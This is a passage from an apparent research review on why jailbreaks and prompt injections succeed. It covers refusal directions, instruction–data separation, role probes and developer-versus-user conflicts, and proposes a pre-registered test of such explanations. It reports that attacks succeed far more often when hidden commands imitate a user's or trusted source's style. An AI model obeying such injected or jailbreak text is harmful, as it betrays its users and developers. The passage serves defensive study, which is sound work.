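The two studies may be compatible. If many directions push a model towards refusal, as Joad and colleagues found, a direction taken from one jailbreak can weaken others that work by a different mechanism. Weakening an attack is therefore poor evidence of how it works. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may share a feature their probes could not detect.

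### Telling instructions from data

Prompt injections may have a more obvious common cause. A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's messages and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of prompt injection to the lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data. They changed the architecture to rotate the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. Models trained with this change resisted injections better, even without safety training. This supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show which injections will succeed against an ordinary model.

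Ordinary models do receive labels that mark where each piece of text came from. To study what models do with these labels, Ye and colleagues put each of a set of web passages under five different labels, such as "user" or "tool" (for material an agent fetches), and trained probes to identify a passage's label from the activations. The wording was the same under every label, so the probes could learn only the effects of the labels.

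They then applied the probes to real conversations in four open models. When they relabelled users' messages as tool output, the probes still gave the "user" role an average probability of 76–88%, and the "tool" role never got more than 20%. The style of the text affected the probes' results more than its label did. The researchers conclude that a model treats a hidden command as coming from its user because the command reads like a user's message.

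Balp-Straffon and colleagues also studied conflicts of authority, in which developer and user instructions disagreed about harmless matters such as format and style. When the user's instruction imitated a jailbreak, two Llama models almost never obeyed the developer. Across eight models, the developer's instruction won between 10% and 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was at the bottom of this range, even though a probe could predict from its activations which side would win. Adding one direction to the activations raised its obedience to the developer from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts, but adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. A probe can therefore predict a model's choice very well without identifying what causes it.

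### Predicting attacks an explanation was not built on

None of these explanations reliably predicts kinds of attack it was not built on. The probes of Ye and colleagues come closest, because they were trained on neutral text without any attacks. The researchers made 626 jailbreak attempts and sorted them by how strongly the probes registered the attack text as the trusted source it imitated. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. For 1,000 prompt injections against an agent, sorted by how strongly the command registered as the user's, the success rate rose from 2% to 70%.

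These differences are impressive, but the same team created both sets of attacks and designed them to vary what the probes measure. Each jailbreak came in two versions, one that imitated the trusted source and one that made the same argument in a different style. Changing the style lowered the success rate from 61% to 10% in the team's tests, so someone who knew only the version could have predicted much of the outcome. The prompt injections provide better evidence because the probes still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each attack claimed. But they varied the text in these experiments and did not directly change the activations, so something else about the text might affect both the probe readings and the outcome.

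A more convincing test would go roughly like this:

1. The researchers fix their explanation, including any thresholds, before anyone collects the attacks.
2. A separate group assembles attempts from several families that the explanation was not built on. It also includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as the question about detecting a bomb, because these expose a misunderstanding of what makes the model refuse.
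3. For each prompt, the researchers derive a probability of compliance from the explanation before the model answers.
4. They run the model and score each family separately. They compare the scores with always predicting refusal, with the family's overall success rate, and with a classifier that reads only the text.
5. They change the activations that the explanation holds responsible, leave the text as it is, and check whether successful attacks now fail while harmless requests still get answers.

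The test would need many attempts. If an explanation identifies 15 of 20 successful attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. If it identifies 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 69–81%. If 20% of attempts succeed, getting 200 successes takes 1,000 attempts for each family of attacks.
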